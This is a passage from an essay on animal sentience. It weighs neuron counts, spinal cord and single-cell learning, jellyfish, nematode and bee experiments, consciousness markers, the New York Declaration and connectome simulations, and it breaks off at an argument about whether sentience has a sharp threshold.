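The cerebellum's wiring may explain why its many neurons contribute so little to experience. In the cerebral cortex, neurons excite other neurons that excite them in return, so activity can continue after a stimulus has ended. The output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, called Purkinje cells, inhibit the cells they reach. Feedback within the cerebellar cortex is also inhibitory, so its circuits cannot sustain activity on their own. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* suggests that this is why people are not aware of what the cerebellum is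 doing. But the missing excitatory loops may not be the whole explanation, because the two structures differ in other ways. For example, the cerebellar cortex has three layers instead of six and represents the body in scattered patches.

The cerebellum can still influence consciousness. *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state* reports that activating Purkinje cells with light helped anaesthetised animals recover, while inhibiting the cells delayed recovery. This doesn't show that the cerebellum produces experience, because something can help keep an animal conscious without producing experience, as a supply of oxygen does.

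The cerebellum might have experiences that the rest of the brain cannot report, as Aaronson pointed out in his dispute with Tononi. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* quotes a 2023 paper in which Tononi and colleagues allow for small conscious entities in the cerebellum, which they call "ontological dust". The article objects that the cerebellum and cortex are too closely connected for these entities to be separate. Even if they exist, their experiences would not be part of the person's. The patients therefore show that a person can be conscious without most of the brain's neurons, but not that the cerebellum feels nothing.

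### How many nematodes would equal one human?

The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* rounds to 300. The other figures are less certain.

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, traced 166,691 neurons in the entire central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, estimated that the brain alone has about 199,000 neurons by breaking brains down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting samples of it.

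Figures for the honeybee vary even more. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, estimated about 613,000 brain cells, while *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives 960,000 neurons.

The human figure comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024) calculates in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that this sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion neurons. A second study, of five elderly women, places it between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), whose group did the second study, defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* and stresses how difficult it is to study human brains after death. The elephant figure comes from a single adult male.

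| Animal | Neurons | Animals needed to equal one human |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 302 | 285 million |
| Fruit fly | 166,691 | 516,000 |
| Honeybee | 613,000 to 960,000 | 90,000 to 140,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 |
| Elephant | 257 billion | One-third |

For the nematode, the calculation is

$$\frac{86{,}000{,}000{,}000}{302} \approx 285{,}000{,}000$$

With Goriely's limits of 61 and 99 billion neurons, the answer ranges from about 202 million to 328 million. The assumptions behind the calculation matter far more than this uncertainty.

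First, it assumes that a nematode has some moral weight. If a nematode feels nothing, an affective sentientist gives it no weight, so no number of nematodes equals a human in moral weight.

Shriver notes that supporters of using neuron counts to measure moral weight also usually assume that weight rises in direct proportion to the number of neurons, though other relationships are possible. If weight rose with the square root of the number, about 17,000 nematodes would have the same moral weight as one human. If it rose with the square, it would take about 80 quadrillion.

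Finally, weighting animals by neuron count assumes that every neuron matters equally. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in its cerebellum. Its cortex has 5.6 billion, about a third of the human figure. An elephant would therefore have three times a human's moral weight if we counted the whole brain, but about a third of it if we counted only the cortex. A nematode has no cortex, so we couldn't use the second method to decide which of its 302 neurons to include.

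Brain cell counts also differ within a species, and few people would conclude that the members with more cells matter proportionally more. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex- and Male-Morph-Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, found that females of a solitary desert bee have an average of 1.44 million brain cells, about 60% more than the males' average of 0.89 million.

A photodiode has no neurons, so a literal neuron count gives it a moral weight of zero. But the count can't show whether something without neurons could feel. If neurons matter only because they process information, we might have to count electronic parts too, and a camera with a million photodiodes would then get more weight than a honeybee.

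### A dish of neurons and a bee

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues reported in the journal *Neuron* that cultures of about 800,000 human or mouse brain cells had learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrodes delivered signals indicating the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. The cultures improved within about five minutes of play.

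Kagan and colleagues called this behaviour "sentience", by which they meant that the cells respond adaptively to sensory input. That is close to the weakest sense of the word and does not imply that the cells feel anything. Other neuroscientists criticised the use of the term.

A honeybee has roughly as many brain cells as one of these cultures but is a much stronger candidate for feeling, so the difference must lie in something other than the number of cells. The bee's neurons form specialised regions that combine information from several senses and control a body with needs of its own. The cultured cells grow in a thin layer on a chip, and the experimenters decide what counts as a hit or a miss. The cells may tend to avoid unpredictable signals, which would be a simple kind of preference, but there is no evidence that these signals feel bad to them.

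Organoids have more structure. In 2025, a team led by Sergiu Pașca at Stanford reported in *Nature* that it had joined four of them into a model of the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. One contained sensory neurons, and the others resembled parts of the spinal cord, the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and the cortex. When the researchers applied a chemical that causes pain in people, coordinated activity spread through the model. A genetic change that prevents people from feeling pain disrupted this coordination, and one that causes extreme pain made the activity too synchronised.

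This model has about four million cells, several times as many as a honeybee's brain. It reproduces part of the circuitry for nociception, but there is no evidence that it evaluates the resulting signals as bad, weighs them against anything or acts on them. It still deserves more caution than the Pong cultures, because its cells form part of a circuit that contributes to pain in humans. If researchers connected it to circuits that evaluate those signals, the case for concern would be stronger even if the total number of cells stayed the same.

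### Does a second brain double the experience?

In his 2006 paper *Quantity of Experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what happens if someone duplicates a brain and both copies go through exactly the same states. There might be two experiences that feel identical, or only one experience with two physical bases.

Bostrom argues that two identical experiences count separately. One of his reasons is ethical. Suppose the universe is so large that every possible experience already occurs somewhere. If identical experiences counted as one, torturing a person would add no suffering to the universe, which is very hard to accept.

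If Bostrom is right, doubling the hardware can double the amount of experience, but whether it does depends on how the hardware is arranged. Suppose an engineer gives every neuron in a brain an identical twin and connects each pair so closely that both always fire together. The result is arguably still one brain, built from thicker parts. If the engineer then removes the connections between the twins, there are two separate brains. The number of subjects seems to have changed from one to two while the number of neurons stayed the same.

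It is hard to say at what point in this separation the second experience begins. Bostrom suggests that intermediate cases can contain a fractional number of identical experiences, such as one and a half. Others may take this as a reason to doubt that experiences can be counted so precisely.

Even on Bostrom's view, a second copy of a headache doesn't make the first one hurt more. Most neurons in a human brain do different work from one another, so the brain isn't 285 million copies of a nematode's nervous system, and we can't tell from the number of neurons alone how many experiences it has.

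A large brain might contain many smaller conscious systems, as Tomasik believes. Shriver says that people who use this idea to support neuron counts usually rely on a small chance of a very large effect, and that equally unlikely possibilities could support the opposite conclusion. The idea also conflicts with a standard method in consciousness research, which uses people's reports to separate conscious states from unconscious ones.

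### Does severe pain need a large brain?

Perhaps a small brain can produce only mild pain. One reason to think so is that more neurons allow an animal to make finer distinctions between good and bad states. Shriver describes two ways this could affect intensity and credits both to the philosopher Henry Shevlin.

One animal might be able to feel three levels of pain and another ten. On the "expansion" account, the extra levels extend the scale, so the second animal's worst pain is worse than the first's. On the "compression" account, the worst pain is equally bad in both, and the extra levels divide the same range more finely. Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer the expansion account.

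The programmer of the four-number program could change the damage signal from −10 to −1,000 without adding a line of code. All the program's estimates would become 100 times larger, but it would make the same choices. If the program had feelings, we could not infer their strength from its size or behaviour.

Evolution provides a better argument for mild pain in simple animals. Severe pain may be useful because it overrides everything else an animal wants. An animal with few competing needs might respond just as well to mild pain. If severe pain required extra machinery or disrupted the rest of the body, natural selection would tend to remove it from such an animal. But if the extra intensity had no such drawbacks, it could persist by chance. This argument also depends more on an animal's way of life than on its number of neurons.

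Other arguments suggest that small animals could suffer a great deal. Tomasik has proposed that the intensity of suffering may depend on the proportion of neurons that are active. If so, a simple animal with most of its neurons involved in pain could suffer more than a human with only a few per cent involved. Shriver cites the philosopher Tatjana Višak's argument that feelings represent how good or bad a situation is for an animal's evolutionary success, compared with the alternatives. Since a beetle can face a situation as bad for its success as any that a human faces, its worst feelings might be equally bad. This assumes that a beetle's best and worst feelings are as intense as ours, which nobody has shown.

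None of these arguments is strong enough to show that brain size limits how bad pain can be. So someone unsure whether an insect feels pain should also be unsure how bad that pain could be.

### What a count can rule out

Neuron counts are most informative when they are very low. A system of *n* elements that are each on or off has at most 2ⁿ states. To distinguish 1,000 situations at a single moment, it needs at least ten elements, since nine allow only 512 states. The loop photodiode has two elements and four states, so it cannot have any capacity that requires more.

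The same calculation rules out very little for a nematode. Even if each of its 302 neurons could only be on or off, there would be about 8 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The nematode's wiring presumably prevents most of these from occurring, but we can't tell which from the count alone.

If we knew the minimum number of neurons that feeling requires, we could rule out feeling in animals with fewer, but animals with more might still not have them arranged in the right way. Nobody knows this minimum, and guesses based on large brains could easily be too high. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, one species of tiny wasp has only 215 brain neurons with a nucleus (it may have others that have lost theirs), yet insects of this size can fly, mate and search for hosts.

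## Evidence from worms, insects, jellyfish, plants and single cells

A neuron count can't show whether a small animal feels anything, so researchers mostly study its behaviour. They then need to know which behaviours an unfeeling nervous system could also produce. The best available comparison is a rat's spinal cord disconnected from the brain. The cord can learn to avoid electric shocks, although few scientists think it feels them.

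### A spinal cord that learns

*Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews about 50 years of experiments on isolated spinal cords. In the main experiment, surgeons cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper back, so the part that controls the hind legs gets no signals from the brain. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging free. According to *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, the experimenters track one leg with an electrode taped to the paw, which touches a salt solution and completes a circuit whenever the leg extends.

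A "master" rat receives a shock to the leg each time the leg straightens, and the shock makes the leg bend. A "yoked" rat receives a shock at the same moments, wherever its own leg is. Both rats get the same shocks, but only the master's leg stays bent for longer and longer, which reduces the number of shocks. The yoked rat's leg just twitches each time.

*Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes a later test in which the difference persists, even though all the rats can now avoid shocks by keeping the leg bent. Former masters learn faster than rats that have never had a shock. The yoked rats fail to learn at all, a deficit that lasts for more than 24 hours and that an observer might well call despair in an intact animal.

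The cord also shows Pavlovian conditioning. If weak stimulation of one leg nerve regularly comes just before strong stimulation of another, the leg's response to the weak stimulus grows. The effect doesn't appear if the order is reversed, and it fades if the weak stimulus later occurs alone. Grau and colleagues also found two effects that psychologists usually explain by attention. The cord learns less about a signal it has already received many times alone, and less about a weak signal that arrives together with a stronger one.

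Some researchers deny that this is true associative learning, because the cord only strengthens reactions it already had. Grau and colleagues reply that the same is true of standard cases of such learning in whole animals. A rabbit that learns to blink at a tone usually already had a slight tendency to do so. Grau and colleagues also report that part of the lasting change in the master rats may lie outside the cord, nearer the muscle.

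The main evidence that nobody feels these shocks comes from people, who lose all sensation below the waist after a severe spinal injury at chest level. This isn't conclusive, since the lower cord might have experiences it can't report, as Aaronson suggested for the cerebellum. But unless we take that possibility seriously, we have to accept that learned avoidance, Pavlovian conditioning and day-long after-effects are possible without feeling. None of them is strong evidence of feeling in a worm or a jellyfish.

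The experiments provide less evidence about abilities that the cord has no opportunity to use. It gets no signals from the eyes or nose and has no food to look for, so nobody has tested whether it could balance avoiding a shock against getting food.

### Single cells

*Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, is a single cell large enough to see with the naked eye. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena repeated an early twentieth-century experiment by squirting plastic beads at it. The cell tended to react mildly at first, such as by bending away or reversing the beat of the tiny hairs around its mouth. If the beads kept coming, it contracted, and eventually it detached and swam away. *Stentor* also stops reacting to harmless taps, which is called habituation. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes this as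 a series of discrete changes in the cell's state.

The evidence that single cells can learn to associate two stimuli is weaker than the evidence for habituation, which involves only one. In one early study, *Stentor* contracted in response to light after an experimenter had repeatedly paired light with electric shocks. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* points out that the study had no group that received shocks alone. The shocks themselves might have made the cells more sensitive to all stimuli, including light.

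The best-known dispute concerns *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that swims. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a platinum wire into a dish of these cells, sometimes baiting it with the bacteria they eat. More and more cells clung to the wire, and they still did when she finally lowered a clean one. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* notes that the effect disappeared when she tested the cells in the dark, so they may have learned to approach the wire's reflection or shadow.

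Critics answered that Gelber's baited wire had left bacteria in the water and that the cells were gathering where the food was. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found that the effect disappeared if they stirred the water before the final test. Stirring would scatter the bacteria, but it might also disturb the cells enough to erase something they had learned. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) argue that biologists dismissed Gelber too quickly because they assumed single cells can't learn.

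*Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* describes a newer experiment on *Amoeba proteus*, which normally moves towards the negative electrode in an electric field. The researchers applied the field while a chemical attractant drew the cells towards the positive electrode. Afterwards, many of the cells moved towards the positive electrode in the field alone, and this behavior lasted 44 minutes on average.

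Even if all of these findings are correct, they would put a single cell roughly level with the spinal cord, and the cell's learning may need very little machinery. *Engineering Basal Cognition*, published in 2026, sets out minimal genetic circuits for habituation and for its opposite, sensitization. The slime mould *Physarum* can learn to ignore an unpleasant chemical and can pass this on by fusing with another slime mould, though part of the "memory" may just be salt that the first one has absorbed.

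### Plants

Plants have no neurons, but they send signals over long distances. In 2018 Masatsugu Toyota and colleagues used plants that glow where calcium levels rise inside their cells. When a caterpillar bit a leaf, glutamate leaked from the wound and a wave of calcium spread to other leaves within a couple of minutes. Those leaves then switched on their chemical defences. The result attracted much attention, partly because glutamate also carries signals between neurons in animal brains.

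This counts as nociception, but it doesn't show that the plant evaluates the damage in any way that goes beyond the response itself.

Some biologists nevertheless think that plants feel. *The CBC theory and its entailments* defends the view that consciousness began with the first cells. On this view, plants inherited consciousness and are sentient, because evolution rarely discards what works. The paper also cites evidence that plants make decisions and learn, and notes that anaesthetics affect them.

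None of this evidence is strong. Anaesthetics also act on cell membranes in general, so they could stop a Venus flytrap from closing without removing any experience. Monica Gagliano and colleagues made the most striking claim about learning in 2016. They grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped tubes where a breeze from a fan indicated which arm would receive light, and reported that the seedlings later grew towards the arm the breeze indicated. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants and with observers who did not know which treatment each plant received, and found no sign of such learning.

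*Debunking a myth* rejects 12 claims for plant consciousness, including the claim that plants and animals have similar electrical signals. *Plant emotion revisited* summarises the reply that plant signals depend on different ions, mainly hydrogen and chloride, and are fundamentally different from animal signals. The difference in ions may not matter much, because nobody has shown that experience requires any particular ion. A better objection is that no known part of a plant brings many signals together and chooses one action for the whole organism, as a brain does.

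Part of the dispute is about words. *Plant emotion revisited* attributes emotions to plants but allows that they may be unconscious. *Plant intelligence dux*, a reply to the critics, argues that they reduced an older botanist's phrase, "the most generalised form of consciousness", to merely responding to stimuli. *Plant cognition after Darwin* traces the question to 1880, when Charles and Francis Darwin compared the tip of a root to a brain.

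### Box jellyfish

The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* is about a centimetre across and hunts among mangrove roots. It has no central brain. *Setting the Pace* describes four nerve centres, one on each side of the body, each with six eyes. According to *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, its skin is one cell thick, so a collision with a root can be dangerous. The jellyfish normally turns away before touching one.

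Until recently, the evidence that jellyfish and their relatives could learn associations was very poor. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) cited only one positive report, about a sea anemone, which later work had failed to replicate.

In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put box jellyfish in a round tank painted with grey and white stripes. The grey stripes looked to the jellyfish like distant roots, so at first they often bumped into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they were keeping about 50% further from the wall, making four times as many successful turns and hitting it half as often. Jellyfish in a plain grey tank, with no stripes to see, kept bumping into the wall.

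The researchers then cut out single nerve centres, each with about 1,000 neurons, and showed them moving grey bars. The nerve centres did not respond. After the researchers paired the bars with weak electric pulses like those a collision would cause, the nerve centres began to send the signals that make a jellyfish turn away.

This shows that the learning happens in the nerve centre, and it makes the jellyfish much like the rat, because in both an isolated piece of nervous tissue learns to avoid something harmful. If that isn't evidence of feeling in the rat's cord, it is hard to see why it should be in the jellyfish. One difference is that the cord is a damaged part of a larger system, while the four nerve centres are the most complex structures the jellyfish has, so if a jellyfish feels anything, they are where we would look.

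### Nematodes that take risks

*C. elegans* often has to choose between danger and food. Experimenters study this choice by putting a barrier of copper, fructose or glycerol between the worm and a source of diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually means food. The worm is more likely to cross when the smell is stronger or the barrier weaker. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six hours without food made worms much more likely to cross a strong glycerol barrier. Infecting the gut with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cancelled this effect. Infected worms still approached the smell and fled the glycerol normally when they met either one alone, so the infection changed how they resolved the conflict between the two.

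If a hungry or ill person did this, we would say they were weighing up a risk. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, argue that the worm's circuitry suggests something simpler. One pair of neurons detects the smell, another detects the barrier, and both send signals to neurons that control whether the worm goes forward or back. In some cases, two sensory neurons and one other neuron are enough to produce the behaviour.

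Suppose the smell contributes +5 and the barrier −7, so the worm turns back. If hunger weakens the barrier's signal to −4, the worm goes forward. The worm just adds up attractive and repellent signals as they arrive, and doesn't need to represent food, its own body or anything else in the world.

Hunger can also weaken an animal's response to danger without the animal weighing the danger against food. Thapliyal, Gopinath and Glauser (2026), in *Starvation transforms signal encoding in C. elegans thermoresponsive neurons*, found that worms deprived of food for an hour still backed away from heat, but after six hours they had almost stopped doing so, whether or not they could smell food.

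Brown and Birch leave open the possibility that nematodes feel something. They note that the worms may be capable of a form of spatial learning, which would suggest richer processing. But evidence about what worms learn is not always reliable. Researchers had reported that worms become less attracted to the smell of butanone after being exposed to it while starving. Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025), in *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, found responses ranging from strong avoidance to increased attraction, and could not explain the variation.

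### Lasting states in worms

Fear and pain usually outlast their causes, whereas withdrawal from a hot surface is over in a moment. Tee, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, shocked nematodes on a patch of food with 30 volts of alternating current. The worms sped up from about 0.1 to between 0.2 and 0.3 millimetres per second and left the food. A five-second shock kept them moving fast for a minute and a half.

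Tee and colleagues compared the worms' response to shock with four proposed hallmarks of emotion. The response persisted, and a stronger shock could make it last longer. It seemed to have negative valence, because the worms ignored food that would normally slow them down. It may also have been general, since a shock changed how the worms responded to something unrelated. The researchers suggest that the response could be a form of emotion "akin to fear".

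The evidence for valence is the weakest. A worm might ignore food because it finds the shock unpleasant, or because the shock has switched off its response to food. Some results are also odd for an emotion. After 45 seconds at 75 volts, the worms moved faster for more than two minutes, but after a full minute at that voltage they didn't speed up at all.

Baskoylu, Kundra and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing a behavioral state*, searched the worm's brain for the source of such states. Repeated unpleasant stimuli gradually put the worms into a state that changed their speed and made them more responsive to the next unpleasant stimulus. Different neurons controlled these changes, working in parallel, tracking past stimuli in different ways and using different chemical signals. Several separate processes therefore make up what looks from outside like a single mood. This shows that a change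 in an animal's behaviour as a whole needn't come from one central state. It doesn't rule out feeling, since human moods may also be made up of separate processes.

A harmless event can also cause a lasting change. In *A single brief cue leaves a day-long internal state imprint in planarians*, Ezomo, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) gave flatworms one brief, harmless touch, and the worms took shorter rests for about a day.

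### Bumblebees, heat and sugar

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would put up with heat for better food. They let 41 bees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders, marked with one colour, always held a 40% sugar solution. The other pair, marked with another colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% sugar, depending on the group. After each bee had made several visits, the researchers heated the surfaces at the first pair to 55 °C.

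When all four feeders held 40% sugar, the hot feeders offered no extra sugar, and their share of feeding fell from 50% to 30%. The less sugar the cool feeders held, the more the bees fed at the hot ones. The cool feeders' sugar content affected the bees' choices even without heat, but the effect was larger when the other feeders were hot. The evidence for this difference is statistically modest (p = 0.039, 32 bees).

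Unlike the worms, the bees chose before they could sense either the heat or the sugar. They had to land to taste the solution. By their last trip, they landed without feeding about half as often as on their first, so they had learned to use the colours or positions. Brown and Birch report a follow-up with empty test feeders, in which ten bees still chose in the same pattern, apparently from memory.

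The experiment shows that a bee's response to heat is not a fixed reflex. It doesn't show that the heat hurts, and Gibbons and colleagues say that it is no formal proof of pain. Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off of this kind. Applied to the bee, they would work like this:

| Mechanism | How the bee would decide | Does it involve feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers how good and how bad each option would feel | Yes |
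| Automatic competition between feelings | It feels or remembers both at once, and the stronger feeling wins | Yes |
| Attention capture | Only one feeling reaches consciousness, and it drives the choice | Yes |
| Habits learned through feeling | Past pain and pleasure have shaped a habit | Yes, but only during learning |
| Unconscious capture | One unfelt drive suppresses another | No |
| Habits learned unconsciously | An unfelt reward signal has shaped a habit | No |
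| A fixed decision rule | Evolution has built in the answer | No |

A fixed rule alone can't explain the bees' choices, because they could not have inherited knowledge of which colour would signal heat. Unconsciously learned habits are much harder to rule out, since the four-number program learns to trade damage against food in this way.

Pain can also make it harder to weigh options. People in pain do worse on tasks that require concentration and give too much importance to stopping their current pain. Brown and Birch suggest a possible test based on this. If present pain captures attention more than remembered pain, a bee sitting on a hot surface might need more sugar to stay than to choose that feeder from memory. This result would help distinguish some of the mechanisms in the table, but it wouldn't settle whether the bee feels anything.

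Other experiments on bees have had mixed results. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* found that injured bees did not prefer sugar water containing morphine to plain sugar water. According to the paper, published in 2017, there were no known reports of bees grooming an injury for long. In 2024, however, Gibbons and colleagues touched bumblebees on one antenna with a hot probe, and for the next two minutes the bees groomed that antenna more than the other.

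There is also some evidence of positive states. In a 2016 study, bumblebees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar approached an ambiguous signal faster, as an optimistic person might. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests that the sugar may only have increased their motivation to feed. In 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that bees became quicker to approach ambiguous signals after meeting a bee that had been given sugar. They had eaten none themselves, so the sugar can't have acted on them directly, but contact with an excited bee could still have made them keener to feed.

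The case for insects is better than that for nematodes. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* notes that fruit flies can learn to link a smell with a shock that comes after the smell has gone, and that insects can reverse what they have learned. Brown and Birch conclude that trade-offs in bees, hermit crabs and fish have some of the features that would connect them with feeling, while trade-offs in nematodes have none.

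### Should researchers assume that all animals are conscious?

Researchers usually decide which animals are conscious by looking for "markers", behaviours or brain features that they associate with consciousness. *The conscious nematode* applies one list of markers to *C. elegans*. It finds that the worm has receptors for harmful stimuli, brain regions that integrate information, a response to painkillers, and sophisticated associative learning. By the list's standards, this is "substantial evidence" of sentience. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine instead assumes that nematodes are not conscious and infers that several of the markers are unreliable.

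The philosopher Kristin Andrews rejects both conclusions. In *All Animals are Conscious* (2022), she argues that the marker method all but guarantees that any animal researchers study will be judged conscious, even a sponge, which has no neurons. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, a summary of a later article, she lists three possible responses to the nematode evidence: accept that the worm is conscious, discard the markers it meets, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious, and she chooses the third.

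Andrews thinks we need a secure theory of consciousness to decide which animals are conscious, and that to build one we should start by assuming that all animals are. Researchers would then ask how a nematode is conscious and how its experience differs from a bee's. She treats the assumption as, in effect, a working hypothesis, and allows in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

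One advantage of her approach is that it doesn't rely on theories based only on humans, which may fit only humans. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding compares relying on such theories to studying only corkscrews and concluding that nothing can open a bottle without a screw. An air-pressure opener would disprove that conclusion. But we can check whether the opener works by trying it on a bottle, and there is no equivalent check for consciousness. We need a theory to find out which animals are conscious, but we can't build a general one without already knowing which are.

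Branding shows that researchers also disagree about what to conclude when an animal lacks the markers. Some say it is probably not conscious. Others, including Andrews, say we can't tell, because its consciousness might work differently from ours. The disagreement matters most for the simplest animals, which have the fewest markers. On Andrews's view, nothing a sponge fails to do could count against its being conscious.

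The assumption's boundary is also odd. It includes sponges because they are animals, but excludes *Stentor* and the slime mould, which are not animals but can habituate. If the assumption is justified because it leads to useful research, it could apply to them too, and then perhaps to the spinal cord. Andrews can reply that any research programme has to start somewhere. That is fair, but an assumption made to guide research is not evidence that a sponge feels anything.

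Those who want positive evidence first need a test they can trust. Bayne et al. (2024) treat it as an open question whether researchers can validate tests for consciousness in beings that can't report what they experience. Brown and Birch take a middle course, keeping the markers but revising them as researchers learn how each behaviour works. The spinal cord results are a good reason to do this, because they show which kinds of learning should count for less. Nobody could use the results without some way of telling strong markers from weak ones.

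### The New York Declaration and its critics

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It says there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at minimum insects, octopuses and their relatives, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs. It also says we should consider the welfare risks to animals when there is such a possibility. The declaration does not list nematodes or jellyfish, but the words "at minimum" do not exclude them.

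Quanta Magazine (2024) described the document as a new consensus. By January 2025, more than 500 people had signed it. That month, Birch (2025) wrote in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that scientific opinion seemed to be moving closer to what most people already believe about their pets.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau disagreed in The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*. He argued that the Declaration is about phenomenal consciousness, but the evidence behind it is about flexible behaviour, which can occur without phenomenal consciousness. People with blindsight avoid obstacles and learn to react to threats that they say they can't see, and he added that even decapitated insects show some signs of learning. He also doubted the claim of wide agreement, since well-known sceptics such as Joseph LeDoux question consciousness even in rodents.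 He worried that premature statements could damage the field's reputation and make research harder to fund.

Lau makes a good point about evidence, and the spinal cord supports it. The point counts more against the claim of "strong scientific support" for birds and mammals than against the claim about insects. A "realistic possibility" is a low standard, and the bee experiments plausibly meet it even if each can be explained without feeling. Lau's blindsight example also omits that people with blindsight can do much less with what they don't consciously see than sighted people can with what they see.

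In *Evaluating animal consciousness*, Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2025) argue that scientists can study animals' feelings. Other critics think the Declaration asks for too little. In *Rethinking Animal Consciousness Research to Prioritize Well-Being*, Baker, King and Lynn object that it doesn't condemn captivity or invasive experiments, and say that the search for markers often causes suffering itself. For example, if Tee's worms really were afraid, the experiment caused their fear.

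### What a copy of the wiring would preserve

If a simulated worm or fly behaved like the real one, people who accept behavioural evidence for the animal would have to decide whether to accept it for the program too. Researchers have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986, but it took decades to turn this into a convincing simulation. In 2024 a Chinese team published BAAIWorm, which connects 136 detailed model neurons to a simulated body in fluid. The virtual worm moves towards food along a zigzag path, as a real one does. The wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection, so the team had to adjust the strengths until the network's activity resembled a real worm's.

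The fly has far more neurons, but in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled nearly its whole brain, using more than 125,000 simplified neurons and about 50 million connections. They estimated how strongly one neuron affects another from the number of synapses between them, and used the chemical each neuron probably releases to estimate whether it excites or inhibits others. Activating the model's sugar-tasting neurons also activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Activating bitter-tasting neurons at the same time suppressed this response. About 90% of the predictions they checked agreed with experiments on real flies.

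In March 2026 the company Eon Systems linked a model of this kind to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain model selected the behaviour, while separate software computed the leg movements. The newer map by Berg and colleagues covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, so later versions may need less of this separate software.

A copy of the wiring preserves which signals can reach which neurons, where signals from different senses meet, and where there are loops. In the fly, this is evidently enough to reproduce some responses to good and bad tastes. But the 2024 model did not simulate learning or hunger, and its neurons were silent until someone stimulated them.

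A wiring diagram leaves out much of what changes an animal's state. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small proteins that can drift to cells the neuron has no synapse with, and *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience* explains that these act together with ordinary transmitters to produce behaviour. In Tee's experiment, worms that couldn't properly make many of their neuropeptides stayed agitated for much longer after a shock. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* adds that dopamine alters the neuron that detects harmful chemicals, although no dopamine-releasing neuron has a synapse with it. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because some signals bypass synapses.

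Researchers could add all of this to a simulation. Functionalists might then accept that the simulation feels something, but defenders of IIT would still say that an ordinary computer lacks the necessary physical integration.

Fed, hungry and infected worms can all have the same wiring diagram, which leaves out chemical changes that affect whether they cross the barrier. In a well-fed worm, a serotonin-releasing neuron called ADF can't detect the smell of diacetyl by itself. Lei and colleagues found that hunger makes ADF produce a receptor for that smell. The neuron then responds to the smell directly and releases a moderate amount of serotonin, and the worm crosses the barrier. Infection makes ADF produce even more of the receptor and release too much serotonin. The excess affects different neurons, and the worm stays where it is.

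## Whether sentience begins at a sharp line

Even researchers who knew exactly how a nematode's nervous system works might disagree about whether the worm is sentient. One side might be mistaken, since a line can be sharp even if nobody knows where it is. But the worm might also be a borderline case, like a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, in which case the question would have no definite answer.

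### Three thresholds and a scale

Someone who asks where sentience begins could mean the threshold for having any experience, for having experiences that feel good or bad, or for being a moral patient.

Consciousness sentientists put the moral threshold where experience begins, and affective sentientists put it where pleasure or pain begins. Theories differ on whether these two points coincide. Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, defends an "evaluation-first" view, which suggests that experience and valence began together. Godfrey-Smith has suggested that some animals might feel good or bad without consciously perceiving anything, and that others might perceive consciously without such feelings.

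Moral weight comes in degrees, so someone could hold that moral status is all or nothing and still think that moral weight rises smoothly from beetles to humans.

### The argument for a sharp line

The argument that experience begins at a sharp line has two premises:

1. Some systems have no experience and others have some, and a series of tiny changes leads from one kind to the other.
2. At every point in the series, it is a definite matter whether there is something it is like to be the system.
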